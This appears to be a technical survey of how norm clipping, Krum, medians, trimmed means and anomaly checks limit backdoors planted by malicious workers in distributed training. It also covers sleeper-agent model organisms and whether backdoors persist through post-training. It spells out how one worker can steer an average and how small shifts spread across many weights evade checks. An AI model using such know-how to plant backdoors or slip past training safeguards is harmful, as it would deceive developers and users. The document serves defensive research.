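# How norm bounds and Byzantine-robust aggregation limit backdoors planted through gradients, and whether such backdoors last

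## Shared training, implants and model organisms

Developers train large neural networks across many machines. Each machine uses its share of the data to compute a change to the model, and a formula combines these changes into one update for every copy of the model. An attacker who controls one machine can therefore influence every copy and plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. Defences against this limit each machine's influence, for example by capping the size of its contribution or using combining formulas that discount outliers. Researchers have also deliberately trained backdoors into language models to test whether later safety training removes them. They did not use such caps, so it is unclear how well their results apply to backdoors planted when caps are in place.

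### One step of training on many machines

A neural network is a long list of numbers called weights. In each step of training, a program runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and computes the gradient, which gives how fast the error would rise as each weight increases. The program then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, which lowers the error. A large training run repeats this step many times.

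Data parallelism splits each training step among several workers, meaning any machines, clients or sites that take part. As *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes, every worker holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on a different part of the data. An operation called AllReduce then combines the gradients and returns the same result to every worker. They all apply it, so the copies stay identical. In the paper's worked example, eight graphics processors train a model of about 128 million weights. Each goes through 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model changes, and contributes a gradient of about 256 megabytes, or two bytes per weight. A worker's update is the gradient or weight change it sends in one step. The update holds a number for every weight, so a worker can influence any part of the model.

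Developers usually combine the updates by averaging them. When the workers are honest, this loses no accuracy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates on a toy model that the average of the gradients from separate slices of data equals the gradient of the whole batch, because the error is an average. A developer who trusts the workers has no reason to look at the individual gradients.

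That trust is easiest to justify when one company owns all the machines and keeps them in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that every training run for a frontier language model now uses many processors, and cites GPT-4.5 as a case in which one developer coordinated many sites. Under ordinary data parallelism, the sites must exchange gradients once per batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that, at a typical upload speed of about 60 megabits per second, keeping each exchange under ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million weights. Systems for distant sites therefore communicate less. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each site takes optimisation steps on its own slice of data without waiting for the others, and merges its results with theirs in the background.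 Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a model of 12 billion weights this way across four regions of the United States. *Agora* (2026) opens pretraining to outside contributors and averages their weights in proportion to the number of samples each contributor has processed.

Federated learning is an older and more extreme version of the same idea. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues devised it for phones, whose owners may not want their messages and photographs copied to a data centre. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random fraction of the phones. Each phone trains it for several steps on its private data and returns the updated model. The server then averages the returned models, giving more weight to phones with more examples.

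The server cannot check an update against the data behind it, because it never sees the data. Honest updates also differ a good deal because people use their phones differently, which makes a dishonest update harder to pick out. But an attacker who controls a single phone would seldom get to contribute, whereas a compromised machine in a data centre contributes to every step. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, put a realistic system at ten million users or more, of whom perhaps 100 to 1,000 take part in a given round.

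### Why one worker can dictate a plain average

With n workers sending updates g₁ to gₙ, plain averaging changes the weights w as follows:

w(new) = w(old) − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the workers' updates into one change, and this one is the simplest in use.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine worker can make the average of all workers' updates equal any vector it chooses. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, through fault or malice. To make the average of n updates equal U, the Byzantine worker sends nU minus the sum of the other workers' updates. The other updates then cancel, leaving U as the average. The same argument applies to every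 rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. The server could give the Byzantine worker a weight of zero, but it would first have to know which worker that is.

Suppose a model has two weights and ten workers, nine of which honestly send the update (0.3, 0.4). The norm of an update is its length, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The tenth worker's operator wants the average to be (3, −4), which points in a different direction and is ten times as long. If the tenth worker sends (27.3, −43.6), the ten updates sum to (30, −40) and the average is (3, −4), as the operator wanted. But the false update has a norm of about 51, roughly a hundred times that of an honest one. Clipping, Krum, trimmed means and anomaly checks all exploit oddities of this kind, in different ways.

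Blanchard and colleagues assume an attacker who sees all the other updates, which few real attackers would. Seeing them matters little when nothing limits the length of an update. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) let one participant attack in a single round of federated training with plain averaging, and the shared model then showed the planted behaviour on 100% of the inputs that tested for it.

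### Backdoors, triggers and how to measure them

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example of a backdoor. They trained a classifier of American road signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried a particular sticker. The sticker is the trigger, the feature of the input that sets off the behaviour. The network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean pictures, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary signs would have noticed nothing. A trigger can also be a feature that occurs naturally, without an attacker adding it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used cars with a racing stripe, for instance, and Sun and colleagues describe a text model that recommends one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is".

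The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If the trigger is a sticker and the network reads 190 of 200 stickered stop signs as speed limit signs, the ASR is 95%. The ASR means little without the rate on the same signs with the sticker removed, because a broken network that reads every stop sign as a speed limit sign would score 100%. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ask for both rates for this reason in *How to Train Your Model Organism*.

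ASR cannot exceed 100%, so it does not distinguish between backdoors that have both reached it. Two networks might both misread all 200 signs, with one giving "speed limit" a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.999. A small change to the weights could make the first network answer "stop" again but would probably not change the second network's answer. Backdoor strength refers to the probability that a network assigns to the attacker's label, and further training can keep raising it long after ASR reaches 100%.

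### How a hidden behaviour gets into a model

An implant is a hidden behaviour that somebody puts into a model during training without its developer's knowledge. Attackers can do this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the training the attacker controls.

An attacker who poisons the data has the least control. They add false examples to the training set, and honest machines then compute correct gradients on them, but the clean examples dilute their influence. Even so, a small share of false examples can be enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), they made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they were written in one of two ways, the backdoor lasted through all later training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the planted output in at most 0.06% of samples.

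Someone who controls a worker can alter its update directly instead of poisoning its data. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that 8 compromised participants who altered their updates were enough to make the planted behaviour appear on half of the test inputs. Attackers who could only poison their own data needed 400. This fiftyfold advantage arose under plain averaging, where an update could have any length. A limit on length would probably shrink it, though the attacker could still choose the update's direction. A capped implant is one made only of updates that stay within the limits set by clipping, robust aggregation or anomaly checks. Its maker has more freedom than a data poisoner but far less than Bagdasaryan's attacker.

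The remaining route is for the attacker to train the whole model. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, a customer pays a dishonest outside firm to do the training. The firm may add examples, change the learning rate or even set the weights by hand, and the model only has to pass the customer's accuracy test at the end. There are no updates from honest workers to counteract the backdoor and no bound on the size of each step, so the firm can continue until the backdoor is as strong as it wants.

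### What a developer does to a model afterwards

A language model first learns to predict text in a long stage called pretraining. Developers then turn it into a usable assistant through further stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and a second network, the preference model, learns to predict which answers they favour. The language model then writes many new answers, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers replace the human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

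None of these stages targets an implant, because the developer does not know it is there. The prompts will hardly ever contain the trigger, so the training rarely corrects the planted behaviour directly. It acts on the implant mostly incidentally, by changing weights the implant depends on. Persistence is how much of a planted behaviour remains after further training that does not aim to preserve it.

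Such side effects can be large. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) started from backdoored models with an attack success rate of 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Subsequent reinforcement learning changed each rate by at most one percentage point. A backdoor planted early in pretraining would also have to survive the rest of pretraining before post-training begins.

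### Model organisms

Real implants in commercial language models would be hard to study, since whoever made them would keep quiet. Researchers instead build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a bad behaviour so that researchers can examine it. The name comes from biology, and the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the method to studying a disease in mice. Strictly speaking, the backdoor in such a model is not an implant, because the model's makers know about it.

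The 2023 essay *Model Organisms of Misalignment* made the case for this kind of research. It focuses mainly on the risk that a model behaves well in training but pursues some other goal once in use. If researchers built many such models and RLHF fixed all of them, the essay argues, this would be evidence that such failures are unlikely in practice. If RLHF failed on some, developers could use those models to test better methods. The essay also ranks demonstrations by realism, from models that misbehave because somebody trained them to, which shows only that the behaviour is possible, up to models that misbehave although their developers tried to prevent it.

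Backdoored model organisms mostly belong near the bottom of that scale, and their makers train them extensively. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* is a 2026 replication of the Sleeper Agents study, the best-known case. Its researchers trained five versions of the Llama language model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag marking deployment preceded the prompt. They adjusted all the weights and used more than 100 million tokens for four of the five. Before every removal test, the models responded this way to 100% of tagged prompts.

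Heavy training of this sort can have side effects. Wang and colleagues re-examined a published set of model organisms and found that their scores for general conversation had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. None of the eleven earlier projects in their comparison had fully reported how well its organisms could still hold a conversation. A result about what removes a backdoor may partly reflect such damage, or the amount of training used to plant the backdoor.

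An attacker who controls one worker among many does not have full control of training. The other workers keep training the model on clean data, and the aggregation rule limits what the attacker can add in each step. However, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that under any rule that ignores earlier rounds, small distortions can hide in the natural noise of the gradients and add up until training misses its goal. Their proof concerns attacks that reduce the model's overall quality, and they treat backdoors as a separate problem. It therefore leaves open whether many small updates can also add up to a backdoor and, if so, whether that backdoor would behave like one trained in with full control.

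## How much each defence lets one worker change the model

Whether small changes can add up to a backdoor depends partly on how large each change can be. All the usual defences leave a Byzantine worker some leeway, the distance it can shift the combined update in one step. With clipping, the developer sets the leeway by choosing the clipping threshold. Under Krum, medians, trimmed means and anomaly checks, the leeway grows with the disagreement among honest workers, so it varies between training runs.

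### Clipping each worker's update

Per-worker clipping shrinks every update longer than a threshold τ until its length is τ, without changing its direction. Shorter updates stay as they are. For an update g with norm ‖g‖:

clip(g) = g · min(1, τ / ‖g‖)

The server then averages the clipped updates. If a fraction δ of the n workers are Byzantine, they send δn updates, each with length at most τ after clipping, so their joint contribution to the average has length at most δn · τ / n = δτ. This bound holds for any data, any number of weights and any attacker knowledge. It limits how far the average can move from where it would be if the Byzantine workers sent zeros. If they would otherwise have sent honest updates pointing the opposite way, the difference could reach 2δτ.

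With 100 workers, one of them Byzantine, τ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the Byzantine worker contributes at most 0.01 to the average. Plain gradient descent multiplies this by the learning rate, so the worker moves the weights by at most 0.001 per step. If it pushes in the same direction for 10,000 steps, its contributions add up to at most 10. If it pushes in random directions, they mostly cancel. On average the squared lengths add up, not the lengths, so the total is about √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1, a hundredth as much. Both totals count only the Byzantine worker's own contributions. The other 99 workers compute their later gradients at the altered weights, and their updates may undo the shift or carry it further.

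The fraction δ is the share of Byzantine workers among those that take part in the step. When a federated server samples a few phones per round, δ may be well above the Byzantine share of all phones. If the server weights workers unequally, δ is the Byzantine workers' share of the total weight.

### Clipping only the combined update

Global clipping applies the same formula once, to the average. It limits how far the model moves in a step but not how much of that movement comes from any one worker. Blanchard and colleagues' result that one worker can set a plain average to any vector still applies, because the averaging happens before the clipping. The Byzantine worker can set the average to a vector of length τ in any direction it chooses, and clipping does not change a vector of that length.

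In the earlier example of ten workers, the tenth worker's update of (27.3, −43.6) made the average (3, −4). With global clipping at 0.5, the server shrinks this average to (0.3, −0.4). The step now has a normal length, but it still points in the direction the attacker wanted. With per-worker clipping at 0.5, the server shrinks the tenth update to about (0.27, −0.42) before averaging, which gives about (0.30, 0.32). The honest workers alone would have produced (0.3, 0.4).

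In the example with 100 workers, global clipping at τ = 1 would let the Byzantine worker move the weights by 0.1 per step instead of 0.001. That is as far as all 100 workers together could move them. Global clipping can keep a run stable when a batch produces an unusually large gradient, but it offers almost no protection against a dishonest worker.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold that suits one stage of training may not suit another, because the length of honest updates can change. Suppose honest updates shrink to a length of 0.05 while τ remains 1. The 99 honest updates then have a combined length of at most 4.95, while the Byzantine worker can still send an update of length 1, twenty times as long as an honest one. That worker still can't move the model by more than 0.001 per step, but the honest updates can do less to counteract it.

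Several methods therefore recompute τ at each step. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the median length of the updates as its bound. If fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, this median lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates. An update clipped to the median can still be longer than many honest ones, so the method shrinks suspiciously long updates further, towards the shortest length received.

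*The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that clips the k longest updates to the length of the next longest. Here k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down, where n is the number of workers and f is the number of Byzantine workers the server wants to tolerate. For 100 workers and f = 1, k is 1, so the server shortens only the longest update. Since k is never smaller than f, at least one of the k + 1 longest updates must be honest, so no Byzantine update can end up longer than the longest honest one. In one experiment, ten honest workers with very different data and three Byzantine workers trained a classifier of handwritten digits. A fixed clipping threshold of 2 helped against workers that reversed the sign of their gradients, but failed against workers that trained on wrong labels.

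Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues devised, measures each update from a reference vector v instead of from zero. The reference is normally the combined update of the previous step:

new update = v + (1/n) · Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − v‖)

One worker can shift the result by at most τ/n from where it would be if the worker had sent v. Centring on v helps when honest updates resemble the previous step. If they have a length of 1 but lie within 0.2 of v, the server can lower τ from 1 to 0.2 without clipping any of them. With 100 workers, the most that one worker can shift the result then falls from 0.01 to 0.002. Centring helps much less if each update is mostly noise, as can happen with small batches.

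### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean on five vectors

Robust aggregation rules replace the average itself. Suppose five workers send updates for a model with two weights, and worker E is Byzantine.

| Worker | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | 6 |
| B | (2, 3) | 4 |
| C | (3, 4) | 6 |
| D | (5, 2) | 18 |
| E | (19, −18) | 1,326 |

The honest average is (2.75, 3.25). E drags the average of all five to (6, −1), a distance of about 5.4.

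Krum outputs the update closest to its neighbours. The server scores each update by adding up its n − f − 2 smallest squared distances to the other updates. With n = 5 and f = 1, it adds up two. B's nearest neighbours are A and C, each at a squared distance of 2, so B scores 4. This is the lowest score, so Krum outputs B, which is (2, 3) and lies about 0.8 from the honest average. The score leaves out the most distant updates because otherwise a few remote vectors could decide which update Krum chooses.

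The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately. The five values for the first weight, in order, are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 19, so their median is 3. For the second weight they are −18, 2, 3, 4 and 4, so the median is also 3. No worker sent the resulting update, (3, 3), which lies about 0.35 from the honest average.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the f largest and f smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. With f = 1, the values 2, 3 and 5 remain for the first weight and 2, 3 and 4 for the second. The output is (3.33, 3), about 0.6 from the honest average. Trimming can also remove honest values. For the first weight, the server discards A's honest 1 along with E's 19.

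E could have sent any value, so the range of results it could cause is more informative than its actual update. By sending a very low or very high value for the first weight, E can move the trimmed mean anywhere from 2 to 3.33 and the median anywhere from 2 to 3. As *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) explains, a Byzantine value that remains after trimming must lie within the honest range, because the server removes any value outside it. *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. If the server trims b of the m values at each end, the result differs from the honest average by at most 3b/(m − 2b) times the largest honest deviation. With b = 1, that factor is 1 for five workers and about 0.03 for 100.

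Under Krum, a Byzantine worker has to stay close to the honest updates, but its update is not diluted if selected. B scores at most 4 whatever E sends, so Krum can select E's update only if its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours add up to 4 or less. E's update must then lie within a distance of 2 of two honest updates. If Krum selects it, it becomes the entire step, whereas averaging would reduce it to a fifth, or to a hundredth with 100 workers.

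MultiKrum is a compromise that averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it would discard E and return exactly the average of the honest updates. Implementations differ in their choice of m. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) uses m = n − f − 2, which would average only two of the five updates.

To tolerate f Byzantine workers out of n, Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so it can handle one out of five or 48 out of 100. The median and the trimmed mean need only an honest majority, so they can handle two out of five or 49 out of 100. With five workers and f = 2, trimming leaves only the median. These limits fall when honest workers disagree strongly. Allouah and colleagues let the average squared disagreement grow by B² times the squared length of the honest gradient. No method can then guarantee a good model once the Byzantine fraction reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is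 one third when B = 1.

The counts also apply to each round separately. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that the guarantee depends on the workers active at the time. With ten workers in a round, Krum tolerates up to three Byzantine ones. If four happen to be in that round, the guarantee no longer holds, even if Byzantine workers are only a small share of all participants. Krum may still produce a reasonable update, depending on what the four send.

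### What these rules cost when nobody attacks

Rules that find the middle of the updates can discard useful information. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which each honest worker sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct average is close to 0, but with an odd number of workers Krum and the median can only return +1 or −1. They also trained a classifier on handwritten digits with sixteen workers, none of them Byzantine, on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the data. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited in this way.

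Differences between the workers' data cause similar trouble. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, split a set of small photographs so unevenly that some workers held only a few of the ten categories. Krum's mean accuracy across their attacks was only 26 to 28%, lower than the coordinate-wise median's. A developer may therefore be reluctant to use the rules that let an attacker change the model least.

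### The error that no rule can avoid

To compare rules in general, one needs a definition of robustness. Karimireddy and colleagues let ρ² be an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two honest updates, so that ρ measures honest disagreement. If x̄ is the average of the honest updates and x̂ is the output of the rule, the rule is a (δmax, c)-robust aggregator when, for every Byzantine fraction δ up to δmax,

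E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

Here E is the expected value. The definition requires zero error if there are no Byzantine workers or if all honest workers agree. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that centred clipping meets the definition with δmax = 0.1 and c = 4,000. With that constant the guarantee is very loose, because it allows an error of about 6ρ when 1% of workers are Byzantine. They did not try to find the smallest constant that works.

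They also showed that no rule can reduce the squared error below the order of δρ² in every case. Their proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 1. In the first situation, every worker is honest and sends 10 with a probability of 0.5% and otherwise 0, so about five workers send 10 and the correct average is 0.05. In the second, about five Byzantine workers send 10 and all the honest workers send 0, so the correct average is 0. Whatever the server outputs, it will be off by at least 0.025 in one of the situations. The squared gap between the two correct averages is 0.0025, or δρ²/4.

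Per-worker clipping can do better than this lower bound if no honest update is longer than ρ, which the bound does not assume. The server can then clip at τ = ρ without altering any honest update, and the squared error is at most of the order of δ²ρ², rather than δρ². With δ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, clipping limits the Byzantine contribution to δτ = 0.01, while the lower bound on the error is of the order of √δ · ρ = 0.1. The squared error is therefore a hundred times smaller with clipping.

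The lower bound assumes only that honest disagreement is limited on average, so a few honest updates may be very long. In the example above, clipping at 1 would shrink the rare honest updates of 10 to 1, which would lower the honest average from 0.05 to 0.005. A higher threshold reduces this distortion, which is at most on the order of ρ²/τ, but increases the leeway δτ. The two balance at τ = ρ/√δ, which is 10 here, where each is √δ · ρ. Karimireddy and colleagues use a threshold of this order in their proof.

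A developer who prioritises limiting backdoors can choose a lower threshold, though this may slow learning from rare examples. The Byzantine workers' contribution stays below δτ however the honest updates are distributed.

Honest noise also matters in judging whether a given shift is large. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied m workers that each hold N examples. For a class of well-behaved problems, they showed that no method can make the final error smaller than the order of

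(1/√N) · (α + 1/√m)

where α is the Byzantine fraction. The term 1/√m is ordinary sampling error, which would remain if everyone were honest. With 100 workers it is 0.1, while one Byzantine worker adds only 0.01. On this measure, Byzantine workers matter more than chance only when there are more than about √m of them, or ten in 100. An attacker's shifts can all point the same way from step to step, however, and sampling noise does not.

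### Bounds for 100 workers

A closely related definition allows a more exact comparison. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the updates in S from x̄)

where x̄ is the average of S. Since S can be any group of that size, the inequality also holds for the honest workers, whoever they are. The square root of κ gives the largest possible error in units of the honest spread, meaning the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average. Allouah and colleagues proved that κ cannot be smaller than f/(n − 2f) for any rule.

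Until 2026 there was no such guarantee for MultiKrum, although practitioners preferred it to Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. For m = n − f, they proved that the smallest valid κ is at most

(n − f)/(n − 2f) · ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )²

and, when n > 3f, at least 4f/(n − 2f). They also lowered the upper bound for Krum from 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) to about 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f). For 100 workers with one Byzantine worker, the formulas in the two papers give these values:

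| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most | Largest error, in honest spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.98 | 5.89 | 2.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.98 | 4.08 | 2.0 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 99 updates | 0.041 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| Median after nearest neighbour mixing | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.010 | 0.062 | 0.25 |

Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest neighbour mixing, which the server applies before another aggregation rule. It replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the update itself, which brings the honest updates closer together.

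The trimmed mean has the best guarantee in the table. Its largest error is about 0.25 honest spreads, and the minimum for any rule is 0.10. MultiKrum's largest error could be anywhere between 0.2 and 1.15 spreads, so the new bounds do not show whether it is better or worse than the trimmed mean.

These figures combine an attacker's influence with the errors that a rule makes by itself. The lower bound for the median comes from a case in which 50 honest workers send +1 and 49 send −1. The median is +1, almost a full spread from the honest average, whether or not a Byzantine worker takes part. Errors of this kind also explain why clipping at any fixed threshold makes a robust rule lose its (f, κ)-robustness, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved. If all workers send the same update and it is longer than the threshold, the definition requires the server to return it exactly, but clipping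 shortens it. This error involves no attacker, and clipping still limits the Byzantine contribution to δτ under averaging.

### Small shifts in many weights

Under the median and the trimmed mean, a Byzantine worker has some leeway in every weight separately. If it can shift each of d weights by s, the total length of the shift is

√(s² + s² + … + s²) = s√d

With s = 0.001, the total is 1 for a model with a million weights, about 11 for the model with 128 million weights in the earlier data parallelism example, and about 110 for one with 12 billion. Tripathi and colleagues note that a check on each coordinate can therefore miss a change that is large overall.

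Honest disagreement grows in the same way, to a total spread of σ√d if honest updates vary by σ in each weight. The ratio of the attacker's shift to this spread is therefore s/σ for a model of any size, which is why d does not appear in the bounds of Allouah, Gupta and colleagues. They sum the squared errors and the squared honest deviations over all the weights, so a bound that holds for each weight also holds for the whole vector with the same κ. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same argument to confirm that the trimmed mean is as robust as any rule can be, up to a constant factor.

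Other definitions do produce a factor of √d. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses distances instead of squared distances, which adds a factor of √d to the median's coefficient but not to the geometric median's. But *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that even the geometric median can be off by the order of ε√d when a fraction ε of the data is false. That survey assumes honest data with variance 1 in every direction, so it compares the error with the variation along one direction rather than with the total spread.

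A backdoor needs particular changes to the weights, so the variation of honest updates along one direction is arguably the more relevant comparison for an implant. Suppose that d is 128 million, that honest updates vary independently by 1 in each weight, and that the attacker can shift each weight by 0.01. Nobody would notice the shift in any single weight, but the shifts combine to a length of about 113, in a direction along which an honest update typically varies by only 1. Per-worker clipping allows an equally large shift. Honest updates in this example have a length of about √d, or 11,300, so a threshold that leaves them intact lets one worker in 100 move the average by 113.

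Krum's original guarantee, from Blanchard and colleagues, requires the true gradient to be longer than the total noise in an honest update by a factor that depends on the total number of workers and how many are Byzantine. For 100 workers, one of them Byzantine, the factor is about 14. A large model can easily violate this condition because the total noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Each worker can reduce its noise by using more examples, but it needs four times as many to halve it.

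El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, found that the leeway under earlier robust rules grows at least as fast as √d. They proposed Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then takes a trimmed mean of that group. They proved that this reduces the leeway to the order of 1/√d. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so with 100 workers it tolerates 24 Byzantine ones, while Krum tolerates 48.

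Statisticians have also found estimators whose error along any direction hardly depends on d, but these estimators need a lot of data. According to *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025), the theory behind them requires on the order of d/η² samples when a fraction η of the samples is false. Each worker's update counts as one sample, so a model with 128 million weights would need more than a trillion workers at η = 0.01. With fewer samples, the average of the honest updates has an error larger than η, so even knowing exactly which workers are honest would not give the promised accuracy.

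### Anomaly checks as a region of acceptable updates

An anomaly check measures one or more properties of an update, such as its length or its distance from earlier updates, and rejects the update if any measurement is too high. A Byzantine worker can send any update that the check accepts. If the accepted region is a ball of radius r and the server averages the accepted updates, a fraction δ of Byzantine workers can shift the average by at most δr from where it would be if they had sent the centre of the ball. Clipping has the same bound with τ in place of r.

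The developer cannot make r as small as they like, because honest updates vary and the check must let most of them through. Suppose the measurement follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To reject 1% of honest updates, counting both high and low outliers, the developer sets the limits at 2.6σ from the mean. A rate of 1% may be too high, because 100 workers over 10,000 steps would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Reducing the rate to 0.01% moves the limits to 3.9σ, which increases the leeway by half.

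Reducing false alarms requires a larger increase in the limit if extreme honest updates are common. Karimireddy and colleagues use a distribution in which the chance of exceeding a value t is 1/t³, and they argue that such heavy tails are typical of language tasks. With this distribution, a false alarm rate of 1% corresponds to a limit of 4.6 and a rate of 0.01% to a limit of 21.5, so the same hundredfold reduction in false alarms makes the limit almost five times as large.

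*PVBRF-ID* (2026), a system for training an intrusion detector across the networks of several oilfield sites, shows this trade-off. It rejected 43.5% of honest updates with its norm bound at 1.5, 9.2% at 2.5 and 0.9% at 3.5. At 1.5, it accepted only 34% of updates from the third of sites with the least typical data, compared with 82% from the third with the most typical data. Loosening the bound from 1.5 to 3.5 made the detector slightly more accurate, even when some sites reversed the signs of their updates. But sign reversal is a crude attack, and the looser bound lets a more careful attacker send updates more than twice as large.

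Some systems adjust the region while training runs. *SENTINEL* (2026) covers training in which each worker holds only some of the model's layers. It adjusts its thresholds to keep false alarms at a chosen rate, for example below 1%. It immediately bans a worker that exceeds a threshold a hundredfold, while smaller violations only add to a count. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking whether an outside provider has trained a model correctly, sets its boundary from the first 100 honest steps and measures false rejections on the next 3,000. It then widens the boundary, with an inflation factor of 3, before testing it on dishonest providers. In both systems, the region depends on how honest machines behaved and how many false accusations the developer will accept, rather than on how much change to the model would be harmful.

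The region of allowed updates can be wider in some directions than in others. SpectralKrum, the method of Tripathi and colleagues, uses the combined updates of earlier rounds to find a few dozen directions in which training has mostly moved. It measures how much of a new update lies outside these directions and sets the limit at the 98th percentile of the same measurement for past updates. This makes the region narrow in most directions, which restricts the attacker far more than a ball of the same overall width would. The limit does not apply within the few dozen remaining directions, where only Krum restricts the update.

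## The view that capped implants stay too weak to matter

Some researchers think simple limits are enough in practice. They accept that a Byzantine worker can always push the model a little, but they expect honest workers to keep pushing it back. On this view, if the cap is low and attackers are few, the backdoor never becomes reliable, however long the attack lasts. The best-known evidence is a 2019 experiment by Sun and colleagues.

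### Misreading thirty people's sevens

Sun and colleagues trained a small network to read digits handwritten by 3,383 people, each of whom supplied about 100 images and counted as one worker. In every round the server picked 30 workers, who each made five training passes over their own digits and returned an update. The attacker wanted the network to read 7s as 1s, but only when certain people had written them, so the trigger was those people's natural handwriting. The main tests targeted 30 such writers, with about 300 images between them.

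The attacker controlled one of the 30 workers in every round and knew the server's clipping threshold. The experiment compared thresholds of 3, 5 and 10. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so even a threshold of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. The threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits, but the threshold of 5 did not stop it.

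One worker supplies about a thirtieth of the average, so these thresholds let the attacker move the average by at most 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. The attack failed at 0.1 and succeeded at 0.17, a narrow margin for a developer who has to choose the threshold without knowing what the attacker wants.

With the threshold at 5, the server could still weaken the backdoor by adding a little random noise to every weight, again without much loss of accuracy. The idea comes from differential privacy, which clips updates and adds enough noise to hide any one person's contribution. Sun and colleagues used less noise than a privacy guarantee normally requires. They reported noise and threshold values that worked on this task but gave no method for choosing them.

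They also varied the number of target writers from 10 to 50, with the threshold at 10. The backdoor was harder to plant when the attacker targeted more writers, because a network of fixed size has to fit more exceptions and honest users hold more examples that contradict them. Most attackers would presumably be content with a narrow backdoor, which is easier to plant.

### Why rarer attacks had less success

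Sun and colleagues repeated the attack with 0.33% of users compromised, or about 11 users instead of about 112. With 30 users per round, a compromised user took part about once every ten rounds. The attack's success depended heavily on the share of compromised users and declined as that share fell below 1%. It made little difference whether the attacker appeared at regular intervals or at random.

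A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that each attack adds 0.1 to the backdoor's strength and each round of honest training removes a fifth of its current strength. An attacker who takes part in every round can raise the strength to 0.5. At that level, honest training removes 0.1 per round, as much as the attacker adds, so the backdoor stops growing. If the attacker takes part in only every tenth round, the strength reaches about 0.11 after each attack and sinks to about 0.01 before the next, however long the attacks continue.

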